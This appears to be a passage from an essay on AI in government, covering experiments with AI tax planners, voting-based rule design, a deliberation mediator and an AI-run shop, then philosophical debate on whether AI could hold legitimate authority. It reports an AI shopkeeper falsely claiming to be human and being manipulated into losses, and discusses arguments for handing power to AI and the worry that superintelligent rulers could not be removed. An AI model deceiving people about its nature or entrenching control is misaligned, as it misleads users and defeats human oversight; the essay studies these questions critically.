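Most of the evidence about planning by AI comes from formal models and from the records of retailers and ministries. Since 2020, researchers have also let AI systems set taxes, divide money, draft political statements and run a shop, all on a small scale. In these early results, several of the systems outperformed the alternatives they were compared with on the measure their designers had picked, so the choice of alternatives matters a good deal.

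### Taxes for simulated workers

A government that raises income tax has more money to share out, but people may then work less. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy to look for the best compromise. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten "years" and returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The planner can observe incomes and trades but not skill.

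The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that bring more reward. A worker's reward is income after tax, minus a penalty for effort. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by total income. Training is difficult because a new tax changes which actions bring workers the most reward, and their response changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

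The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe)

τ is the tax rate on the next coin that someone at a given income earns, and G is the weight the government gives to people above that income. α depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, is how strongly incomes respond to tax. If G is 0.4 and α is 2, the best rate is 26% when e is 0.87 and 9% when e is 3.

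In the experiment, a standard regression on the simulated incomes gave a value of e of about 0.87, but Saez's formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the formula assumes that one worker's response to tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder also reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them.

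In a simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as his formula, which is a useful check on the method. In the richer economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by over 12% on equality times productivity, and by over 8% on a measure that favours poorer workers. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller gains with ten workers give some reason to doubt that the advantage would hold for millions of people.

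With four workers, the planner also set a strange tax schedule, with the highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on either side. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of such schedules. The workers learned to reduce their tax by earning more in some years and less in others. For example, if the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50.

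An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes a test on paid volunteers in the United States. In simulation, that version's planner had beaten Saez's formula by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. When people played, the two scored about the same on that measure, but the AI's taxes beat every alternative on another measure that gives more weight to the poorest players. The researchers had switched off trading because they couldn't design a usable interface for it. Trade was how one worker's taxes affected another's income, so switching it off may have removed much of the AI's advantage. People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone and trapped rivals in corners, which the software workers had not learned to do.

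A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents its simulation as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the resulting policies in the real world.

### Rules that players vote for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to win votes, to try to avoid writing down a measure of welfare. Four people play a game in which one receives 10 coins a round and the other three each receive an equal amount between 2 and 10. Each player decides privately how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so they earn more by keeping their coins and sharing in what the others contribute.

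Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and each poor player puts in both of his coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three well-known principles divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

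Each rule has a drawback. In the experiments, contributions fell over time under equal shares. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players soon gave generously, but the rich player had little reason to, since in this example she gets back half of what she put in.

DeepMind trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players contributed and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that these imitations would vote for. New players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for real money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which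 is statistically a tie.

The AI's rule also won 63.3% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received. This is a fair test of whether people can easily find a popular rule for this game, but weaker evidence about skill in general, because the AI had learned from thousands of earlier players.

Unlike the tax schedules, the winning rule is easy to describe. It pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

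Koster and colleagues also trained a version on software players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started out unequal, this version paid nearly everything to the three poorer ones. The rich player stopped contributing, which left less for everyone to share, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule based on human behaviour. This result is a reason for caution about the AI Economist, whose simulated workers were also selfish.

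The game leaves out most of politics. Players were rich or poor by chance and could not leave or lobby, and in every unequal game the poor outnumbered the rich by three to one. Koster and colleagues accept that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities. They also reject "AI government" and see their method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to use. Erman and Furendal think citizens must set the agenda together, and could add that the players voted only on the two rules they were given.

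### Statements for people who disagree

Several of the same researchers also built a system to mediate political disagreements, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group will support, the participants criticise the draft in writing, and the system revises it.

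It does this by simulating an election. One language model writes many candidate statements, and another uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. According to a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

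For comparison, one participant in each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's lead over these amateurs was clear but modest, and we can infer little from it about how the machine would do against professionals. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions.

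People's opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. If nobody is neutral, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. Groups that only read one another's paragraphs showed no change. But in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, opinions converged similarly. Good mediation may therefore matter more than who provides it, and the machine's main advantage would be that it takes seconds instead of minutes.

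The machine's drafts reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions exactly that weight. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. Still, the majority gained members more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine can't check facts, so if a group starts with a false belief, the machine could produce a well-written statement of that belief. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and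 say the machine should be one part of a larger process.

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may have rated the machine's statements highly because they thought the system was more objective than it is. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that a person had written the statements. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, criticises the machine for aiming at agreement and leaving out the direct contact between people that democratic deliberation also needs.

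I find the worry about opacity in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* more serious. The model may predict the wrong rankings for people who don't write standard English, and the simulated election would then count them as voting for something they don't want. They can still criticise the draft, but they have no practical way to learn that the prediction was wrong.

Tessler and colleagues measured such changes of opinion immediately after the sessions, so how long they last is also unclear. *Beyond argumentation*, a related experiment in which people discussed politics with an AI, found mixed results in a follow-up a month later.

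### A shop and a market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial with the safety company Andon Labs in which Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt.

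When Anthropic reported on a second phase that December, it said that the shop had lost money in the first phase and that Claudius had at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees had also goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

The cubes recall Mises's point that a manager, unlike an owner, doesn't lose his own money. Claudius was told to make a profit, but it lost nothing itself when the shop lost money. This is weak evidence about what AI can do now, because it comes from one month at one shop, with an old model and customers who were partly playing a game. It does show that letting an agent talk to its customers gives them a new way to cheat it.

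Anthropic later had Claude agents trade goods with one another. Its *Project Deal* reproduces an exchange in which an agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its owner had let it buy itself a present for under $5. One playful exchange proves nothing about markets run by agents, but it raises a problem for Hayek's account of prices. The price of tin is informative because buyers give up something else to get it. Other traders learn very little about what anybody needs from a $3 bid by an agent with no use for ping-pong balls. Agents that bid for things their owners want would avoid this problem, as hired buyers do.

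### A planner that could hardly lose

In June 2026 Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero compared a planner with a market in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. A program generates imaginary economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In one version of each economy a planner sets output for every sector, and in the market version firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The program then gives each version a "loss", a weighted average of eleven failures such as unmet need, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

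The planner's mean loss over ten economies was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. Its loss was lower in every economy and under every set of weights the program tested. Fernández Salguero ran a hundred more economies, and the planner had the lower loss in all of those too.

He then explains why this doesn't show that planning is better. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random, so about 59 of the 150 sectors are expected to have no firm (150 × (149/150)^140). In the representative economy he checked, 61 sectors (40.7%) had none. No firm could move into an empty sector, however high the price rose there, while the planner had a target for all 150.

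Only the planner uses the input-output table. Firms can produce without buying inputs, which should help them. But the scoring compares the planner's total output with what households want, without subtracting what industry uses. In the earlier two-product example, Leontief's equation required 120 units of steel to leave 60 for households. This program would count all 120 as available to households, so the planner could produce only half its target and still show no shortage.

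The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does. It has the planner raise the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand when capacity allows, but has no similar rule for the market. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the market left 78%. This result mostly supports giving priority to essentials, which a market economy can do through rationing or public reserves.

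In a separate test, participants who exaggerated their needs did worse than those who told the truth, but an auditor already had a good estimate of each participant's true need. Soviet planners could also have stopped factories from padding their reports if they had known roughly what each factory needed.

Running more economies under the same rules can't correct any of this. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test, in which the firms and the planner face the same input-output table, firms can enter new sectors, and the figures come from a real country. Until someone runs that test, the difference between 0.10 and 0.31 mostly reflects how the program configured the losing side.

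### Who chose the goals

People chose the measure of success in all these experiments, and in the AI Economist that choice could change which tax policy ranked higher. Of the policies compared with the AI's taxes, Saez's formula always beat the US federal schedule on the measure that favours poorer workers, but the federal schedule often beat Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity. The simulation could not determine which measure was right.

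People still have to make this choice when they train a system on votes. DeepMind's researchers decided that a simple majority would win, and a rule that also needed the rich player's consent might have been quite different. For the Habermas Machine, they chose the voting rule and vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that a predecessor of the machine could weigh everyone equally or consider only the person who disagreed most.

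The programmer Simon Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions, which told it to make profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

People also chose the participants, whether paid volunteers, a sample of the British public, Anthropic's own staff, or software. None of the systems could change its goal or bring in people the designers had left out. The experiments therefore provide evidence about AI that makes decisions within goals people have set, but almost none about AI that sets the goals itself.

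## From Plato to 2016: whether knowing best gives a right to rule

In Plato's *Republic*, the sailors on a ship fight over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation. They call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato used the story to explain why cities ignore philosophers, who he thought were best fitted to govern. Epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, has had defenders ever since. An AI that made better public decisions than people do would have much the same claim to power as Plato's navigator.

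Suppose, with invented figures, that a country pays a benefit to people whose health prevents them from working full-time. A panel of doctors spends a week on each of 1,000 old claims to find out who qualified. The benefits office's best official had decided 850 of them correctly, and a machine learning system decides 940 correctly. The system weighs thousands of pieces of information in a way no claimant or official can follow. It now refuses a woman with a joint disease and orders her to repay $900 she received while her claim was pending. Philosophers disagree about whether the system's accuracy gives her any duty to obey.

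### Extra votes and voting exams

John Stuart Mill wanted most adults, including women, to have a vote, but thought the educated should have more than one. He argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is power over other people, and that some people's judgement is worth more than others'. He would have used occupations and examinations as evidence of good judgement, opened the examinations to the poor, and limited the extra votes so that the educated could not outvote everyone else combined. He would also have denied the vote to anyone on parish relief, the public support of his day, so the woman in the example might have had no vote.

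Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, would deny some adults the vote for incompetence, the ground on which every democracy already denies it to children. He starts from juries that ignore the evidence, believe conspiracy theories, or convict a man because he is a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, and the state would wrong him by enforcing it, even if he happened to be guilty. From this Brennan draws a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly by force, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Governments make decisions with such effects all the time, and voters choose the governments, so he concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters. A state might try to secure this right with an exam like a driving test.

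A single vote almost never changes an election, so one ignorant voter might seem harmless. Brennan thinks so many voters are ignorant because they have little reason to study politics when their own vote won't matter.

The competence principle seems to favour the benefits system. If the office keeps relying on its official, it will get 90 more claims wrong in every thousand, and the claimants can't opt out of the result. But the principle also covers how someone reaches a decision. Brennan says that a defendant can reject the verdict of a jury that decided his case irrationally, however well it decided all its other cases. The woman could likewise say that 940 correct decisions don't show that the system handled her claim competently. She could ask an official for his reasons, although he might not give his real ones, but nobody can give her the system's reasons.

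### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, first developed decades earlier, is that an authority must serve the people under it. Under his main test, the normal justification thesis, a directive binds you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following it than by relying on your own judgement.

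A hiker, for example, has good reason to avoid avalanches. If a ranger who knows the snow orders her to turn back, she is more likely to stay alive by obeying than by judging the slope herself. Raz adds that the ranger should base the order on reasons the hiker already has, such as her safety, and not on his own wish to go home early. The hiker should let the order replace her judgement about the slope instead of weighing the two together.

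An accurate AI seems to pass this test easily, at least as an authority over officials, who already have a duty to pay the right people. If the best official overrules the system whenever he disagrees with it, he will still get only 850 claims right, whereas he would get 940 right by deferring to it.

The woman's position is less clear. A refusal doesn't require her to do anything, but the order to repay the $900 does. She has reason to return money she wasn't entitled to. If the system is better than she is at judging whether she was entitled to it, the test suggests that she should repay it.

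Several of Raz's own conditions limit this conclusion. One is that authority covers only matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. That probably includes assessing a claim but doesn't include choosing a husband, so an AI that knew which man would suit the woman best would still have no authority to order her to marry him.

People must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and thinks the condition causes trouble for the whole account. An opaque system could still meet the condition, because the woman could learn from a published audit that the system is right 94% of the time without understanding how it works. But the average may not apply to her. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claimants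 had rare diseases, and that the system was right about only 28 of them while the official was right about 35. The system would still have been right about 912 of the other 950. By the normal justification thesis, it would then have authority over the official in common cases but not in rare ones. The woman would need to know whether her case is common or rare, and she can't easily find out if she doesn't know what information the system uses.

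*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority makes up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it has no justification if obeying brings back similar problems. If the official makes mistakes because he misreads medical records, and he also types those records into the system, deferring to the system may help much less than the audit suggests.

The system might also reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. If it has learned that people in one district rarely qualify, it may refuse the woman partly because of her address, which has no bearing on whether she can work. That seems to break the rule that directives should rest on reasons people already have. But Raz allowed authorities to use some indirect methods when these lead to better decisions overall, so he might not have ruled this out.

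After the philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed a counterexample, Raz also denied that passing his main test is enough to give someone authority. McBride (2011) discusses this reply in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Other critics doubt that the service account can explain democracy. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the authority of democratic decisions can't come entirely from how sound they tend to be.

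### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that those people should rule, and he calls this the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

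Estlund thinks the inference fails because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Political power needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. People who believe that their race has a right to rule others can't veto a justification, but a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund doesn't say exactly which views qualify, so much of the argument depends on an undefined term.

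Estlund also doesn't think fairness is enough. A coin toss treats everyone equally because nobody can influence the result, but few people would feel bound by laws chosen that way. Democracy's authority therefore depends partly on its getting things right more often than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong. Democratic laws bind people in the same way, within limits, because they come from the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. He allows that more accurate procedures may exist.

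A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 seems to support democracy more strongly. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority will choose it about 73% of the time, and with 10,000 voters, about 98% of the time. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem, because prejudiced voters can do worse than chance and many political choices have more than two options. The theorem would also be of little use to an AI ruler that polled 10,000 copies of itself, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

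In the benefits case, the woman could reasonably dispute the office's standard of accuracy. Doctors may discount pain that they can't measure, and a system that agrees with doctors will discount it too. For Estlund, her reasonable doubt would mean that the system's accuracy gave it no authority, even if the doctors were right. But if parliament had adopted the system after open debate, the law might bind her anyway, as he thinks an unjust but properly passed tax can. His objection therefore applies much less to an AI that carries out a democratic law than to one that claims power because it knows best.

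Brennan replies that he never said experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people shouldn't be. But somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and people can reasonably disagree about that too. Those who pass a voting exam might share biases that the exam doesn't detect. Brennan expects them to vote better than the public as a whole, but accepts that a reasonable person could worry about this. He concedes that restricting the vote may be unjust, but argues that letting incompetent people vote is worse.

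Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that the objection doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. A group may know best about a few decisions for a short time without being wiser in general. This limited kind of authority is probably the easiest to justify for AI. A system that only assesses disability claims, against a standard that claimants helped to set, would be much harder to reject reasonably than a philosopher king.

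### Equal standing and consent

Some defenders of democracy would object to rule by the wise even if everyone agreed on who the wise were. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society must treat people's interests equally, and in a way they can see. People tend to misjudge other people's interests and favour their own, so someone with less say than her neighbours has grounds to think that her interests count for less. Niko Kolodny argues in "Rule Over None" (2014) that people have an interest in not being anyone's social inferior, and that an equal say over political decisions helps to protect that interest.

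Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, doubts that this kind of argument works against a machine. An AI ruler wouldn't live among its subjects or expect privileges from them, so obeying it wouldn't make them inferior as obeying a king does. He adds that people who value democracy only for its results would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to a reliably better AI.

But someone at the ministry chose the benefits system, and someone at the company that built it can change it, so the woman is still under other people's power. The system may also apply only to some citizens. If benefit claimants have to accept an unexplained score while company directors can argue with a human tax inspector, the system has helped to create a social hierarchy, even though it has no place in that hierarchy itself.

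Lechterman also considers the argument that people under an AI's rule would feel alienated, because the laws would no longer be their own work. He finds it unclear how much this should count against a large reduction in injustice.

Another possible answer to the question of who made someone boss is that people consented. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund objects that they could then consent without realising it, when the purpose of requiring consent is to let them decide. The woman's signature on her benefits application is weak evidence that she agreed to the office's system, because she needed the money and had nowhere else to apply. Other people can't consent for her either. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but nearly half did not.

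Estlund proposes "normative consent" instead. If you would be wrong to refuse an authority that asked for your consent, your refusal has no effect, and you are bound as if you had agreed. He thinks people would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system and, by analogy, to a decent democracy.

*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* uses this argument against him. If the duty to consent comes from the need to solve serious moral problems, people should consent to whichever procedure solves them best, democratic or not. The woman might then be wrong to refuse the system that gets 940 claims right. Estlund could answer that nobody has a duty to consent to a procedure that she can reasonably reject. In that case, normative consent adds little to his defence against a more accurate ruler, which depends mainly on the requirement that a procedure be acceptable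 to qualified points of view.

### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), carried this debate over to software. Algocracy is rule in which algorithms make or fix public decisions. Danaher was not thinking of machines that seize power, but of ordinary systems that collect and sort the data officials rely on, sometimes with a person still making the final choice. He distinguishes two worries about them. One is that they gather people's data secretly, which is a matter of privacy. The other is opacity, the condition in which those affected by a decision cannot learn or understand how it was reached. His argument concerns opacity, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

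1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise allows results to matter too, and Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on them as well as on procedure. A procedure could treat everyone with respect and still lead to terrible decisions. But he thinks that if only results counted, mistreating a witness could be justified as a way to get more accurate evidence.

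Danaher thinks that treating the woman as an equal means letting her examine and challenge the factors behind the decision, though she needn't know every detail. It wouldn't be enough for the benefits office to tell her that its system identifies people who are able to work. Human government often falls short of this standard, since few people can follow a tax code without an expert. Danaher accepts this, but sees our present dependence on experts as a compromise we should give up if we can.

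He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't fill an order without the software because only it records where each item is. Public systems could become even harder to understand, because companies and governments keep many of them secret, people often can't explain the outputs of machine learning programs, and each new program is built on top of others. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the step from opacity to illegitimacy. He thinks opacity makes a system illegitimate only when it leads to violations of other rights and duties.

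**Resistance.** The technology critic Evgeny Morozov urged people to sabotage such systems to protect democracy. Danaher doubts that sabotage would work, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also doubts that it would be right. Algorithms can help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, and they may treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do, provided the programmers don't build in the same prejudices. If the benefits office switched off its system, it would make 90 more mistakes per thousand claims, and some people who can't work would be left with no money.

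Danaher then considers accommodation, which means keeping the systems while still letting people take part. The most familiar way to do this is human review. European law at the time gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer can't check reasoning that she can't follow. If the law allowed only systems that experts can follow, ordinary citizens would have to trust the experts, and epistocracy would replace algocracy.

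His other options are meant to make citizens more capable. Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning, but making everyone as clever as the cleverest person alive wouldn't help with a system that even that person can't understand. Citizens could record officials, as officials record them, but the recordings wouldn't show how an algorithm works.

People could also have AI assistants to interpret the government's AI, but they would then depend on whoever built the assistants and might defer to the assistants just as blindly. Danaher points to chess, where teams of a person and a computer played best at the time, but strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Merging human minds with the algorithms would avoid that problem, but he considers it highly speculative, and it might eliminate the separate individuals whose participation he wanted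 to protect.

Danaher thought the most promising answer was to combine two of these methods. The law would permit only systems that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement would bring more people up to that level. He was pessimistic about it because the enhancements might not arrive in time or might go only to the rich.

The legal half of this proposal could do some good without the enhancements. Suppose a list of twenty questions with published scores gets 910 of the 1,000 claims right. The benefits office would make 30 more mistakes than with the opaque system but 60 fewer than with its best official. The woman could see which answer lost her the benefit, and if it was wrong, she could bring a doctor's letter to prove it.

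## 2020 to 2026: whether anyone could owe obedience to an AI that governs better

People can object to the benefits office's system because it gets 60 claims in a thousand wrong, nobody can follow its reasoning, and the claimants had no say in adopting it. Recent writers have asked whether people would owe obedience to an AI without these faults.

Suppose the voters of a country put an AI in charge of making its laws, and it does better than any government has by the standards people use to judge governments. It has no interests of its own, it publishes reasons that an ordinary reader can follow, and the country votes every four years on whether to keep it. This year it brings in a fuel tax that will cost a delivery driver $600 and prevent about 400 deaths from dirty air. Does the driver have a duty to pay the tax if he voted against the AI?

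Most people think he would have to pay if an elected parliament had passed the same tax, and it isn't obvious why the AI's tax should be different. It's also unclear which of the AI's four advantages would create the duty to pay. One way to find out is to remove the advantages one at a time and see which objections return.

Good results alone don't settle whether anyone owes an AI obedience. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that people who write about automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Legitimacy concerns whether someone should have power over others at all, whereas fairness concerns how they should use it. Public acceptance doesn't make a system legitimate either, though some writers treat it as if it does. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came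 out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect people to misjudge automated systems more often, because people stop questioning what they use every day and tend to take a computer's output as objective.

A follower of Raz isn't confused in this way, since Raz had an argument for why better decisions can give someone authority. But the 400 lives can't establish that authority without the argument.

### The case for handing over

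Lechterman observes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that few people have argued outright for giving machines all political power. Three weeks later, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) came close to doing so in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once the systems are coherent, well tested and "aligned", meaning that they reliably have the values people meant them to have.

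Adelstein wants these AIs to reflect on moral philosophy and change their values as they do so. He thinks locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. A ruler bound to the values of 1700, for example, would have kept permitting slavery.

This defence is hard to dismiss. In a country of ten million voters, the driver's vote gives him almost no control over the fuel tax, so he loses little by giving it up. The people whose lives the tax saves have far more at stake than a vote. One reader, in the comments Forethought published under the essay, added that most people are already cut off from political power and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do now. A compromise that keeps a human veto as a safeguard can waste the AI's advantage, as happened when the benefits official overruled the better system every time he disagreed with it.

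The point about the driver's single vote is weaker than it seems, because if ten million people each give up almost nothing, together they give up all their control over the law. When a reader asked how anyone could trust a bodiless AI to value life, Adelstein replied that people should hand over decisions if they have guarantees that it will. This condition makes his claim harder to refute, but it leaves open whether anyone could ever give such a guarantee.

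### If citizens can't vote it out

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an unelected AI that governs as well as the elected one and still explains its laws, but that nobody can remove. He calls it Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*.

Slater responds to the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected parliaments with groups of about 300 people chosen by lot. Each group would make law in one area, such as farming, and its members would serve three years. Guerrero thinks these groups would follow public opinion more closely than politicians and make better laws, partly because there is less to gain from bribing someone with so little power for so short a time. Slater answers that if those two benefits were all that mattered, an AI could provide more of both. Landru learns everyone's opinions from surveys or social media and can change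 a policy immediately.

In Slater's story, politicians begin by copying Landru's proposals. Eventually one politician goes against its advice, the results are bad, and the public votes in a referendum to let Landru make every decision from then on.

Slater thinks this society has lost something even if its citizens would have chosen every law. He compares it to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. She has a complaint even if she would have ordered the same furniture. Neither she nor Landru's citizens authorised the decisions made for them. Slater values authorisation because he thinks a people, like a person, is autonomous only if it is responsible for the shape its life takes.

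Autonomy in this sense develops over many years, so one referendum isn't enough. Slater considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but he doesn't say how often people would need to vote. Fifty years seems too long, since someone who turned 18 just after one vote would be nearly 68 at the next. The driver's vote every four years gives him about as much say over who governs as most citizens of democracies have. That may not console him, because he lost the vote and the people's collective autonomy isn't the same as his own, but elected governments also tax people who voted against them.

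The election would not satisfy Erman and Furendal, because their "democratic minimum" requires people to have an equal part in making the rules. The driver can help dismiss the AI, but the election doesn't let him propose a grant for electric vans in place of the fuel tax. An AI that had to put such proposals to a public vote would come closer to the minimum. An AI that only drafted bills for a parliament would be a mandated body, which Erman and Furendal already allow.

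Social contract philosophers would disagree about how much the election matters. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) judge governments' present use of AI by the standards of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and find that it meets none of them. The imaginary AI would do better. Hobbes wanted above all a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace, so he might have accepted the AI without any election. Rousseau held that people should make the laws they live under, and an AI that wrote all the laws would fail that test even if it were elected repeatedly.

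Citizens could also keep the legal right to vote the AI out but be unable to enforce it. One of Adelstein's readers asked another AI to criticise his essay, and the criticism it produced was that no legal mechanism could make systems far more intelligent than humans give up power once they controlled a country's infrastructure.

### Laws nobody can explain

In a version of the case with an election but no explanations, the driver can see that the AI's laws usually turn out well, but nobody can tell him why it chose a fuel tax.

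Slater thinks the election would then lose much of its value, because people can't authorise what they aren't informed about. To be responsible for a law, citizens must be able to understand at least some of its content and the reasons for it. They needn't all follow the AI's explanation, as long as some people can follow it and explain it to the rest. Slater mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set the question for a referendum on abortion. An AI could play a similar part if it gave its reasons and the public then voted on its proposal.

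This condition may be easier to meet than Slater suggests. A patient can authorise an operation if she knows its purpose and risks, even though she couldn't follow the surgeon's reasoning. Similarly, the voters could know that the tax falls on fuel, should prevent about 400 deaths and will cost drivers $600 each, without knowing how the AI compared it with a thousand alternatives.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that people who hold governing power owe the whole political community an explanation of how they use it. Reasonably competent members of that community must be able to check that those in power have the authority they claim and use it properly. MINT Lab's summary of his argument, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, describes a "publicity requirement": people must be able to know widely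 about governing power and challenge it if need be. Opaque systems may make this impossible. So the driver's neighbours have a claim to the AI's reasons even if they don't own a car. A record of lives saved wouldn't be enough, because it can't show whether the AI gave any weight to drivers' losses.

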